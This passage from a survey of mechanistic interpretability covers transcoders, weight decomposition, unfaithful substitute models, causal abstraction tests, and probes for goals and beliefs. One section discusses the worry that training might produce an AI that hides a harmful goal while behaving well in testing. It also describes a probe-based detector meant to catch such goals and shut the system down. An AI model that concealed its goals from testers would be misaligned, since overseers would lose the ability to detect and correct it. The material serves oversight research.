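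Gao and colleagues tested this on two tasks with the same four-layer dense model. The first task used a channel that encodes the type of quotation mark. They gave the dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark and shifted the model's activations towards the values for a single one. The probability that the model would close the string with a single mark rose steeply.

The second task was to put a colon after "while True" but start a new line after "return True". In the sparse model, one channel is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except", all of which should end in a colon. The researchers prompted the dense model with "return True" and shifted its activations towards the values for "while True". This raised the probability of a colon, but less steeply than in the first test. They say this result is consistent with a partial edit of what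 the dense model represents.

These tests show that the dense model uses information along directions found with the help of the sparse one, but they provide little evidence about the rest of each circuit. The dense model might detect quotation marks with quite different neurons, as long as the result ends up in a direction that the bridge can translate. The hybrid losses make large differences less likely, because the models must be able to take over from each other at any bridge, but two blocks can still turn the same input into the same output by different steps. An explanation carried over from the sparse model also inherits any mistakes in the sparse circuit, and Drori found such mistakes in smaller models.

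Using bridges doesn't avoid the computation needed to train a sparse model either. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing it by training a bridged model only on text about one important subject, such as deception or refusal. They think this could help support an argument that a frontier model is safe, though it wouldn't explain the whole model.

### Rewriting the activations

Sparse autoencoders don't require a second language model. They describe what a layer's activations contain, but not how the following neurons turn some features into others. Transcoders are meant to fill this gap. A transcoder T reads the input x of a layer of neurons N and predicts the layer's output from a few active features, by minimising

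‖N(x) − T(x)‖² + λ × (penalty on active features)

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders. Researchers can replace every layer of neurons with its transcoder and trace circuits from feature to feature in the resulting replacement model.

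Anthropic (2025) describes its research as finding features and then the circuits through which they interact. Each of its attribution graphs shows these circuits for a single prompt. Each node is an active feature, and each edge shows how much one feature contributes to another. If a feature has an activation of 3 and adds 0.5 to a later feature per unit of activation, the edge between them has a weight of 1.5.

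The features come from cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. This makes the graphs smaller, because one feature can replace a series of features that only strengthen the same signal from layer to layer. Gao and colleagues note that attribution graphs have revealed circuits for a variety of behaviours in production models, but don't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. The general connections between features are so noisy that researchers need a separate graph for each prompt.

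### Rewriting the weights

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) split up a network's weights instead of its activations. They look for components that add up to the original weights W:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

The components should be simple, and only a few should matter for any one input. One advantage is that removing a component, say P₃, corresponds to changing the original network's weights from W to W − P₃, whereas removing a feature from a transcoder may not correspond to any change in those weights.

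Getting an accurate decomposition can be difficult. Yan and colleagues tested VPD, a more recent method of this kind, on one weight matrix in GPT-2. The original version improved slowly and then levelled off, leaving the model's predictions too inaccurate for a fair comparison of circuits. They had to change VPD's objective to include it in the comparison. VPD's developers might have achieved better results with it, since Yan and colleagues were comparing it with their own method.

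Their own method, sparse weight decomposition, chooses its two sparse matrices A and B to minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

over activations h recorded on sample text, with a limit on the number of nonzero entries in A and B. This limit forces some errors, and the objective puts them where they do the least harm on the sample text. A version that uses no text minimises ‖W − AB‖² instead. When A and B together had a quarter as many nonzero entries as W, this version came closer to the original weights, with a relative error of 0.366 compared with 0.415. But the version that used text predicted new text better.

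The method needs fewer connections than its competitors. To test whether the sparsity or just the splitting explains this, Yan and colleagues also split a matrix exactly into two dense factors. The resulting circuits needed more connections, so the sparsity matters.

After the decomposition replaced all 48 matrices of GPT-2 Small, retraining the nonzero entries reduced the loss from 3.90 to 3.44. A sparse model trained with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens, not counting those used to train GPT-2 itself, and the sparse model used 2.9 billion. On two of four tasks, the two methods gave circuits of similar quality. On the other two, ablating the decomposition's circuits harmed performance, while ablating the sparse model's circuits barely harmed it or improved it.

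Yan and colleagues also edited the original GPT-2 weights, using one unit of the decomposition to strengthen the answer "down" to the prompt "The opposite of up is". The edit raised the score of "down" relative to "left" by 0.216, which increases the odds by about 24 percent, and hardly affected seven unrelated prompts. For a similar change in the answer, it had smaller side effects than an edit based on a random unit, but an edit that used the prompt's own activations had even smaller ones. The unit therefore gives some control over the original model, but this result covers only one prompt and doesn't establish what the unit normally does.

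### The same outputs by different steps

The central danger with any substitute is that it may reproduce a network's outputs by different steps. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple example. The network to explain takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. For each number, it needs only two neurons:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random lists learns this solution easily. Olah then made 5 percent of the training examples identical, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 in the rest. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on this list and produces all three 1s at once. The penalty on active features encourages this because it is smaller for one active feature than for three. But the original network has no such feature, so anyone who studied the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network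 had memorised the list.

If the first number in the list drops from 1 to 0.5, the network lowers the first output and leaves the other two at 1, whereas the memorised feature would lower all three together. Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the two models' Jacobians, tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The penalty removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. He calls the work very preliminary and doesn't think the Jacobians should match perfectly in real networks, because superposition blurs them.

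Olah also thinks that replacing a network one layer at a time limits how far the substitute can diverge from the original. Similarly, two sorting programs that must have the same memory contents after every step are probably the same program. Cross-layer transcoders weaken this limit because an early feature can write a later layer's output in advance.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a handmade two-layer network. The network receives four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either +1 or −1, and computes whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer compares each pair, and the second combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly for all 16 possible inputs, but never used a feature in the second layer. Instead, it replaced the two-step calculation with a lookup table,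 in which four first-layer features detected the four inputs whose answer is yes and wrote that answer directly.

The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because letting an active feature write to more layers adds little to the penalty, while activating another feature adds more. The same thing may happen in real language models. On GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while ordinary transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true circuits in these models.

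### Simplified models on new kinds of input

A substitute that works differently can seem accurate until the inputs change. Friedman and colleagues showed this by simplifying the keys and queries in the second attention layer of their bracket models, which determine where that layer attends. They kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most on 1,000 training sequences. With four dimensions left, the simplified model almost always agreed with the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers.

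The original model could handle some sequences nested 11 and 12 levels deep, deeper than any in training, on which a simplified version with eight dimensions did badly. Another simplified version, whose second layer attended only to the position with the highest score, did slightly better than the original on deep nesting, so someone who studied it would have overestimated the original's performance.

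Friedman and colleagues think the simplified models that kept only a few dimensions captured coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even. These are enough for most familiar sequences, but the original model also relies on finer distinctions to handle new ones. A direction can vary little across the sample data and still be essential for unusual inputs. Sparse weight decomposition could have a similar weakness, because its usual objective allows errors on activations that are rare in the sample text.

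The problem also appeared in four-layer models trained on Java code. Simplifying one attention head at a time changed more predictions on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was a head that seemed to be an induction head. For names that had already occurred in the code, simplifying this head reduced agreement with the original model to 75 percent on Java and as little as 61 percent on the other languages. All of these models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger errors.

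### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Good scores may also not mean that a sparse autoencoder's features are real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of four designs explained about 67 percent of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the features, with one finding 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which activates a fixed number of features for every input, recovered 99.9 percent.

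With a more realistic mixture of common and rare features, all four designs explained 71 percent of the variation. But TopK found 43 percent of the features, while the others found 7 to 9 percent, mostly the common ones. This is another example of the identifiability problem, in which many different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations about equally well.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones. One baseline had fixed random directions for its features, and another had a fixed random encoder. A third could adjust its feature directions, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. The researchers report that the baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained autoencoders. The baselines scored 0.69 compared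 with 0.72 at identifying concepts from single features, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 at editing facts, such as which country Paris is in.

The near-ties are weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than they seem. With fully random directions, the editing score was only 0.57 to 0.62, and a baseline of this kind explained 58 percent of the variation, compared with 85 percent for a trained autoencoder. The looser baseline did much better, but it isn't really random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting direction. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, like the one in this test, nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to a random one, so the looser baseline can learn a lot. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* would have counted a similarity of 0.6 as a match.

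Other studies also question the scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoders produce similarly interpretable features whether a transformer's weights are trained or random, so interpretable features are not evidence of anything the transformer learned. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the standard set of tests and concluded that researchers should stop using two of the measures in it. Even the most reliable measure did not reliably distinguish variants of the same design. Korznikov and colleagues say their results criticize how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not the method itself, and suggest that new designs should have to clearly beat the random baselines.

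### Tests for a substitute

To explain a dense model, a substitute should give the same outputs and respond in the same way to corresponding internal changes, including on kinds of input not used to build it. The cross-layer transcoder for the four-input network matches the network's outputs perfectly but would fail an intervention test. If someone blocked the first layer's results from reaching the second, the original network could no longer compute the answer, but the transcoder still could, because its first-layer features write the answer directly.

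Intervention tests require a way to translate a change in one model into a change in the other, which bridges and weight components provide. For a transcoder feature, researchers can add its direction to the dense model's activations and check whether later layers respond as the circuit predicts. This tests what the feature does but not how the dense model computes it, because the addition bypasses that computation. They could also test the computation by changing the layer's input slightly and comparing the effects on both models, as Olah's Jacobian penalty does. For a stricter test, they could copy an intermediate value from one run into another in both models and compare the results.

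In a discussion of the cross-layer transcoder results, one commenter suggested testing the four-input network on values other than +1 and −1. The commenter cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions on new inputs. One of the researchers replied that two models can agree on new inputs and still use different methods. The commenter's standard would be enough for researchers who wanted only to predict behaviour if they could test every kind of input. Since they can't, they have more reason to trust a substitute's predictions about untested inputs if it also matches the dense model's intermediate steps.

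## When a high-level description is true of a network

Copying an intermediate value from one run into another is a way to compare two networks, or to compare a network with an algorithm that a person has written. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such an algorithm is a correct simplified description of a network. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) propose this theory as the foundation for mechanistic interpretability, which they see as the search for intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify a network's opaque details.

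### Two models and a map between them

The theory treats the algorithm as a high-level causal model H, whose variables have names and meanings, and the network as a low-level causal model L, whose variables are activations. An alignment assigns each high-level variable its own group of activations and a function that maps the group's values to values of the variable. Some activations may not be assigned to any variable. For example, in OpenAI's circuit for closing strings, the variable "type of quotation mark" corresponds to one residual channel, and the function maps positive values to double and negative values to single.

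Let τ stand for all these translations together. In the definition that Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) use, H is a constructive abstraction of L if, for every input x and every intervention i on the network,

τ(Lᵢ(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x))

The left side is the result of running the network with certain activations fixed by i and then translating the output. The right side is the result of translating the intervention first and then performing it on the algorithm. The two sides must be equal. For example, if the intervention flips the sign of the quotation channel, the network should close the string with the same mark as the algorithm does when "double" is changed to "single".

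Without interventions, the equation requires only that H and L agree on ordinary inputs, as any two correct programs for the same task do. Interventions make it a test of mechanism, and they make Ayonrinde and Jaburi's demand for matching intermediate steps precise, because τ defines a match. The algorithm H can still be much simpler than the network L, with few connections even if L is dense.

### Swapping a partial sum

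*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, each from 0 to 9. One hypothesis is that the network computes S = a + b at some location and then outputs S + c. To test it, a researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6), then repeats the base run with the activations at that location replaced by those from the source run. This is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the exact result can be predicted from the hypothesized algorithm. The source's S is 9 and the base's c is 3, so if the hypothesis is right, the network should output 12 instead of 6.

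A rival hypothesis is that the same location holds S = b + c and that the network then adds a. The two hypotheses give the same output on every ordinary input, so testing on those inputs cannot distinguish them. An interchange intervention can distinguish them, but only with some source inputs.

| Base | Source | If S = a + b | If S = b + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 11 = 12 |
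| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 9) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 14 = 15 |

The first source doesn't separate them because it exceeds the base by 3 in every position, so the output is the same whether a or c comes from the base. With the second source, an output of 12 is consistent only with S = a + b.

The 1,000 possible inputs make a million pairs of base and source, few enough for a computer to test them all. For language models, researchers have to test a sample of pairs. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of tested swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. On a yes-or-no task, guessing would match about half the time, so a score of 50 percent may not be evidence that the algorithm describes the network.

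The measure compares only final outputs, so even a score of 100 percent doesn't show that a network meets the full definition. Someone could add a variable P = a × b to the algorithm, have it affect nothing, and align it with activations that don't affect the network's output. Swapping P would then change neither the algorithm's output nor the network's, so P would pass every test even if the network never computed a × b.

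Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences contain several interacting words such as "every", "no" and "not". A tree-shaped algorithm, which combines short phrases into longer ones, gives the correct answers. A network based on BERT, an early transformer, reached 88 percent accuracy, and swaps showed that it partly followed the steps of the tree. An LSTM, an older type of network, reached 46 percent and showed no such structure.

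### Learning where a variable is stored

These early tests aligned each variable with its own set of neurons, and researchers had to search through possible sets. The search misses any variable that is spread across neurons shared with others. Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

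The network answers yes if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive, which is true only for (1, 1). The natural hypothesis that h₁ holds the first input and h₂ the second fails when tested with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If it were true, replacing the base's h₁ with the source's would change the answer to yes. But the replacement only raises h₁ from −0.34 to 0.60, so h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is −0.26 and the network still answers no.

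The hypothesis about the algorithm is right, and only the coordinates are wrong, because the weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. Rotating the hidden values back makes the first coordinate equal x₁ and the second equal x₂. The same swap then gives a total of 0.08 and the answer yes.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns such rotations by gradient descent. It multiplies the activations from the base and source runs by an orthogonal matrix R (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). In the dimensions assigned to the variable, it replaces the base run's values with the source run's. It then rotates the result back, and the network completes its computation. Training adjusts R, but not the network's weights, to make the network's answers after these swaps match the algorithm's. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this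 as activation patching in a transformed basis. In the original method, researchers choose how many dimensions a variable gets. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a version for the language model Alpaca that also learns this number.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a network that receives four items, w, x, y and z, and decides whether the items match in both pairs or in neither, written (w = x) = (y = z). They found an alignment, with 100 percent accuracy, between the network and an algorithm that first computes the two equalities and then compares them.

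They also reached 100 percent on a language task, with a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Closer analysis showed that the aligned activations stored the identities of the two words separately. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so the test couldn't distinguish a stored relation from the two words that determine it. In the equality network, by contrast, the representations of the two equalities did not break down into representations of the items. A hypothesis can therefore score perfectly even when a finer one describes the same activations better.

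### Swaps that should change nothing

An interchange intervention usually changes the algorithm's answer and checks whether the network's output changes to match. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* instead makes every swap that should leave the network's behaviour intact if the hypothesis is true, and measures how much performance drops.

Suppose a network receives three numbers, and the hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D checks whether either condition holds. Under this hypothesis, the third number and a fourth part, C, don't matter. A's activations on the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) should be interchangeable, because both first numbers exceed 3. B's should not be, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 doesn't. C's activations can come from any input.

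The algorithm works backwards from the output. For each part that matters under the hypothesis, it picks a random input that matches the original one on that part's supposed meaning, then does the same for the parts that feed into it. All other parts receive activations from unrelated inputs. A single run therefore combines pieces of many inputs. If the network's average loss barely changes, the hypothesis has passed a demanding test.

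When OpenAI's researchers pruned their sparse circuits, they replaced the activations of the removed parts with averages, but Redwood Research prefers to use real activations from other inputs. Redwood argues that "this part doesn't matter" normally means that the part carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network would run equally well without it. If a part is +1 on half of inputs and −1 on the other half, its average is 0, a value that later layers never otherwise receive. Using the part's value on a random input removes the information but keeps the part within its usual range.

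Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. One of their hypotheses is that an early attention head computes the proportion of open brackets, and two later heads use that proportion to check whether there are as many open brackets as closed ones. They also used the method to test and refine accounts of induction heads.

Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing cannot eliminate all incorrect hypotheses. One reason is that vague hypotheses permit few swaps. At the extreme, a hypothesis that every part of the network matters and depends on every detail of the input permits no swaps, so it passes automatically. The score is therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of how specific the hypothesis is.

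### Many explanations of one small network

Even when hypotheses are precise, many may pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's tests single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to enumerate its circuits.

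They first looked for circuits by running every possible sub-network on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates whose values are consistent from layer to layer. This gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit and 45,543 in total.

One neuron can fit several descriptions, depending on which activations we count as 0 and which as 1. For example, a neuron whose activation is half the sum of two binary inputs takes the values 0, 0.5 and 1. It computes OR if we count 0.5 as 1, and AND if we count 0.5 as 0.

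Méloux and colleagues then started from algorithms instead. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler gates. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then combines the results. Of 56 such algorithms, they tested two on this network, looking for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate gates under interchange interventions. They found 159 alignments with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

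As the networks' hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced both numbers, but adding gates beyond four did not reduce them further. The reduction is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to fit many abilities into the same weights.

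The totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately, and requiring binary variables turns one neuron with three values into two conflicting readings. The matches to two different algorithms are harder to dismiss, because each passed the test that researchers usually treat as strong evidence.

It is less clear how far the result extends to large models. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined pretrained language models from three families, testing every subset of the neuron groups that a demonstration of a circuit would report. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

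### Maps that do the work themselves

A second challenge is that the theory allows maps other than the rotations DAS uses. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an abstraction still holds for any version of the network whose variables translate one-to-one into the original ones. Rotations meet this condition, but so do countless more complicated functions.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without a restriction on the map, any network that performs a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task, under conditions they consider reasonable. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must preserve enough information to distinguish all inputs, and must have some activations that produce each possible answer. The network must also have enough room for the algorithm's steps in the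 right order.

The network that adds three numbers shows roughly how this works. Suppose it computes a + b first, and someone wants to match it to the rival algorithm, which uses S = b + c. Since every input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can translate those for (1, 2, 3) into a = 1 and S = 5. Swapping in S from (4, 5, 9) gives a = 1 and S = 14. The map must now translate this pair back into activations, and any unused ones that make the network output 15 will do. The swap then succeeds even though the network itself never computes b + c.

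Such a map needs complete knowledge of the network and the inputs, so the proof alone doesn't show that anyone would find one by training. To check this, Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality experiment with three kinds of map: the simplest assigned variables to individual neurons, another was linear like the one in DAS, and the third was a reversible neural network. The apparent difference between layers depended on the choice of map. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which on its own would suggest that the equalities are easiest to find in earlier layers, but with the neural map it was nearly perfect in every layer. Even in a network with random weights, the most complex maps exceeded 80 percent accuracy.

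Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet neural maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size.

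These untrained models fall outside the theorem, which assumes that the network performs the task. They are experimental evidence that a flexible map can supply an ability the network lacks, much as Drori's pruning produced circuits for a nonsensical task. But on a third algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first item before computing the answer, no map did much better than 50 percent. The researchers suspect that their neural map was too small, because the hidden states seemed to contain the first item.

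### Narrowing down the explanations

The most common safeguard is to allow only linear maps, which assumes that networks store the relevant variables linearly. In the largest Pythia model, the results fit that assumption fairly well. An eight-layer neural map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, whereas the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively appealing but say that they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have contributed to the accuracy measured.

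*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead by combining causally unrelated features into something that imitates the hypothesised variable. With a somewhat more flexible map, researchers could make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether its verb was singular or plural. If no linear map can find a variable, the network may still represent it in nonlinear form. The paper therefore recommends more flexible maps when simple ones fail, combined with harder tasks.

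Researchers had the same argument about probes and did not settle how complex a probe may be. Their partial solutions included measuring how much a probe can memorise and reporting its accuracy together with its complexity. Untrained networks can provide a similar check here. If a kind of map scores 100 percent on a network with random weights, the same score on the trained network is no evidence that training produced the algorithm.

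Testing on new inputs catches maps that have memorised their training data. In the Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training set. When Sutter and colleagues gave the two sets different names, accuracy on the test set was low. This test assumes that a real mechanism also applies to the new inputs, and that researchers know which differences to test. A map may also fail only because it had too few examples to learn from. Circuits have a related weakness. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can yield a substantially different circuit.

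Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation that passes, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework recommends. This is reasonable if the network has no redundant parts, but networks often have them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. With B fixed at 0, A alone gives the right output, and with A fixed at 0, so does B. These two circuits are equally small, so choosing the smallest doesn't decide between them. Both also misdescribe the network, which uses A and B together.

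Interventions on single nodes solve this case. If X is 1 and someone sets A to 0, the full network still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. Setting B to 0 refutes the circuit with only B in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts every result. Méloux and colleagues similarly recommend that an explanation account for all of a network's states and give causal reasons for leaving parts out.

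The choice of intervention still matters. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), corrupting one part at a time finds every part of a chain but misses parallel routes, while restoring one part at a time does the opposite. The paper also cites evidence that Llama-2 7B, a language model from Meta, has several routes that produce the same answer simultaneously, so the problem isn't limited to toy examples.

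Finally, one could accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions posit different entities but make the same predictions. Someone who wants only to predict or control a network can use whichever explanation does that well. Defenders of DAS have answered some critics this way.

This reply assumes that the explanations agree wherever it matters to the user. "The network adds three numbers" and "it adds the first two and then the third" are compatible, because the second only adds detail. But S = a + b and S = b + c can't both be true of the same location, since they predict 12 and 15 for the same swap. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in circuit analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. That would be a serious problem for a company that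 has to file one explanation with a regulator, because another analyst could follow equally good practice and reach a conflicting one.

### Models with a built-in map

If a designer decides in advance where each variable is represented in a network, nobody has to search for a map from variables to locations and risk finding a spurious one. Tracr assigns these locations in compiled transformers, Transformer Programs use named slots, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses training. In this last method, researchers choose a causal model, assign its variables to locations in an otherwise ordinary network, and train the network so that interchange interventions at those locations have the results that the causal model predicts.

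This largely removes the problem of unrestricted maps, because the map is fixed before the test. To show that the trained network follows the causal model in general, researchers would also need to test swaps on inputs unlike those in training. Compiled models and Transformer Programs don't need such tests, because their correspondence to the high-level description is exact by construction.

A built-in map establishes one description of the network, but other descriptions at the same level may still pass the usual tests under different maps. Someone who summarises hundreds of lines of a Transformer Program as "it sorts by counting smaller numbers" also needs a new map, from the program's variables to the summary's, and has to test it like any other.

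Steerling's named concepts also have a fixed location, but their names may still be inaccurate. A swap test could reveal the gender information in the "sports" variable only if the test also covered pronouns.

A built-in map also covers only the model that has it. To apply a sparse model's circuit to a dense model, OpenAI's researchers had to train bridges, which are again learned maps. These bridges are close to linear, which limits the computation they can add but again requires assuming that the model stores information linearly. A useful control would be to train bridges to a dense model that cannot do the task. If edits through those bridges still produced the right answers, the bridges would be supplying the mechanism.

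## Searching for beliefs, goals and plans directly

Testing for causal abstraction requires an algorithm to compare with the network. Researchers can write one for adding three numbers, but not for everything a language model does when it plans a project. Some researchers therefore start with a property they care about, such as having a goal. They define the property, work out what a network with it must contain, and look for that. This top-down approach is part of high-level interpretability, which explains networks in terms of concepts, algorithms, beliefs or goals instead of single neurons and weights.

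### Detecting an objective

In 2023, Paul Colognese and co-workers proposed a research agenda for detecting an AI's objectives. They worried that training might accidentally produce an AI that had a harmful goal but behaved well during testing. Testers would then be unable to detect the goal from the AI's behaviour, but they might find it by examining its internals.

They define an internal objective as the criterion that an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to choose actions that lead to its target. A follow-up post, *Internal Target Information for AI Oversight*, argues that an agent needs some information about its target to distinguish actions that lead to it from actions that don't. The agent must have this information before it reaches the target, so an overseer who could read it would have time to intervene.

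The group's first experiments used image-processing networks that steer a mouse through a maze. One network had learned to reach a piece of cheese, another to reach the top-right corner, and a third had random weights. The group predicted that probes would find the cheese's location more easily in the later layers of the cheese network than in those of the other two, since only that network needs it to choose a path. They also predicted that in mazes with both cheese and a red gem, probes would find the cheese and the mouse in the cheese network's later layers, but not the gem. Both predictions held, although the gem was already harder for the probes to find in the input image.

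They then used the probes in a simple detector that records the network's activations for one move in each of 1,500 mazes, trains probes for the two objects, and shuts the system down if the gem scores higher than the cheese. The detector did not shut down the cheese network.

The detector has serious limits, most of which the group acknowledged. It can't distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it, because both require the cheese's location. It needs a list of possible targets in advance. It doesn't work for the network that goes to the top-right corner, because all three networks contain information about that corner. The group also had no way to locate the action-selection mechanism, so they assumed it was in the middle and later layers.

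The results are also only correlational, because the group probed the activations without intervening on them. In earlier work on networks of the same kind, Turner and colleagues found parts of the activations that represent the cheese, and changed where the mouse went by adding vectors to the activations. This is causal evidence that the network uses such information, but it doesn't locate a complete objective.

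A later post, *Notes on Internal Objectives in Toy Models of Agents*, shows why even a simple objective can be hard to read. Suppose a small network controls a thermostat with a target of 20 degrees. One neuron computes ReLU(20 − T) and another computes ReLU(T − 20), where T is the room temperature. At 17 degrees they output 3 and 0, and the heating turns on because the first value is larger. The target appears in the neurons' constants, 20 and −20. But doubling the incoming weights and constants and halving the outgoing weights changes the constants to 40 and −40 without changing the network's behavior. Anyone who read only the constants would then conclude that the target was 40 degrees.

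The post also describes an imaginary planner that simulates the result of each possible route through a maze and chooses the one with the highest value

V = −(|mouse x − star x| + |mouse y − star y|)

A route has a value of −5 if it ends two columns and three rows from the star, and 0 if it ends at the star. No single weight contains the target. To find the target, an overseer would have to isolate the part of the network that computes V, recognise that it evaluates outcomes, and search for the input it values most. The post concludes that interpreting this process would probably require advanced mechanistic interpretability, so the top-down search would also need bottom-up tools.

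The agenda's stated aim was to find a way to detect target information or show that the task is too difficult. These notes did neither, since they treated both agents only in theory, and they open with a warning that their quality is low. Colognese's other posts discuss methods and benchmarks for detecting hidden cognition. *Trying to isolate objectives*, a related attempt, looked for the structure that corresponds to a reinforcement-learning model's objective. Its author later judged much of the approach poorly thought out.

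*Searching for Goals* reports a more definite result from a small agent in a toy open-ended environment. The agent had goal-dependent reflexes that researchers could partly redirect to other goals, but it had no long-term goal-directed reasoning that they could redirect. So an agent can pursue goals without containing anything like the planner's value function, and a detector designed to find such a function would miss that agent.

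Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by observing behaviour or by probing internal states. The maze makes this plausible, because "it wants the cheese" and "it wants the yellow object" describe the mouse equally well if the cheese is the only yellow object. But the two descriptions predict different behaviour once the maze also contains a yellow star, so researchers can test those predictions even if the choice of description depends partly on the observer.

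### Listing a system's attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes interpreting AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. This requires more than knowing which concepts are active, because an interpreter has to identify both the proposition and the system's attitude to it. For example, a system that represents "this group is often denied loans" might believe that this happens or aim to make it happen.

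Chalmers calls the long-term aim thought logging. A thought logger would take the full computational state of an AI system and list its most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 percent confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. Better versions would also record the reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms behind it. Since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, a complete log could be infinite. One solution is to log only currently active attitudes, which a network would encode in its activations, and leave out the standing beliefs stored in its weights.

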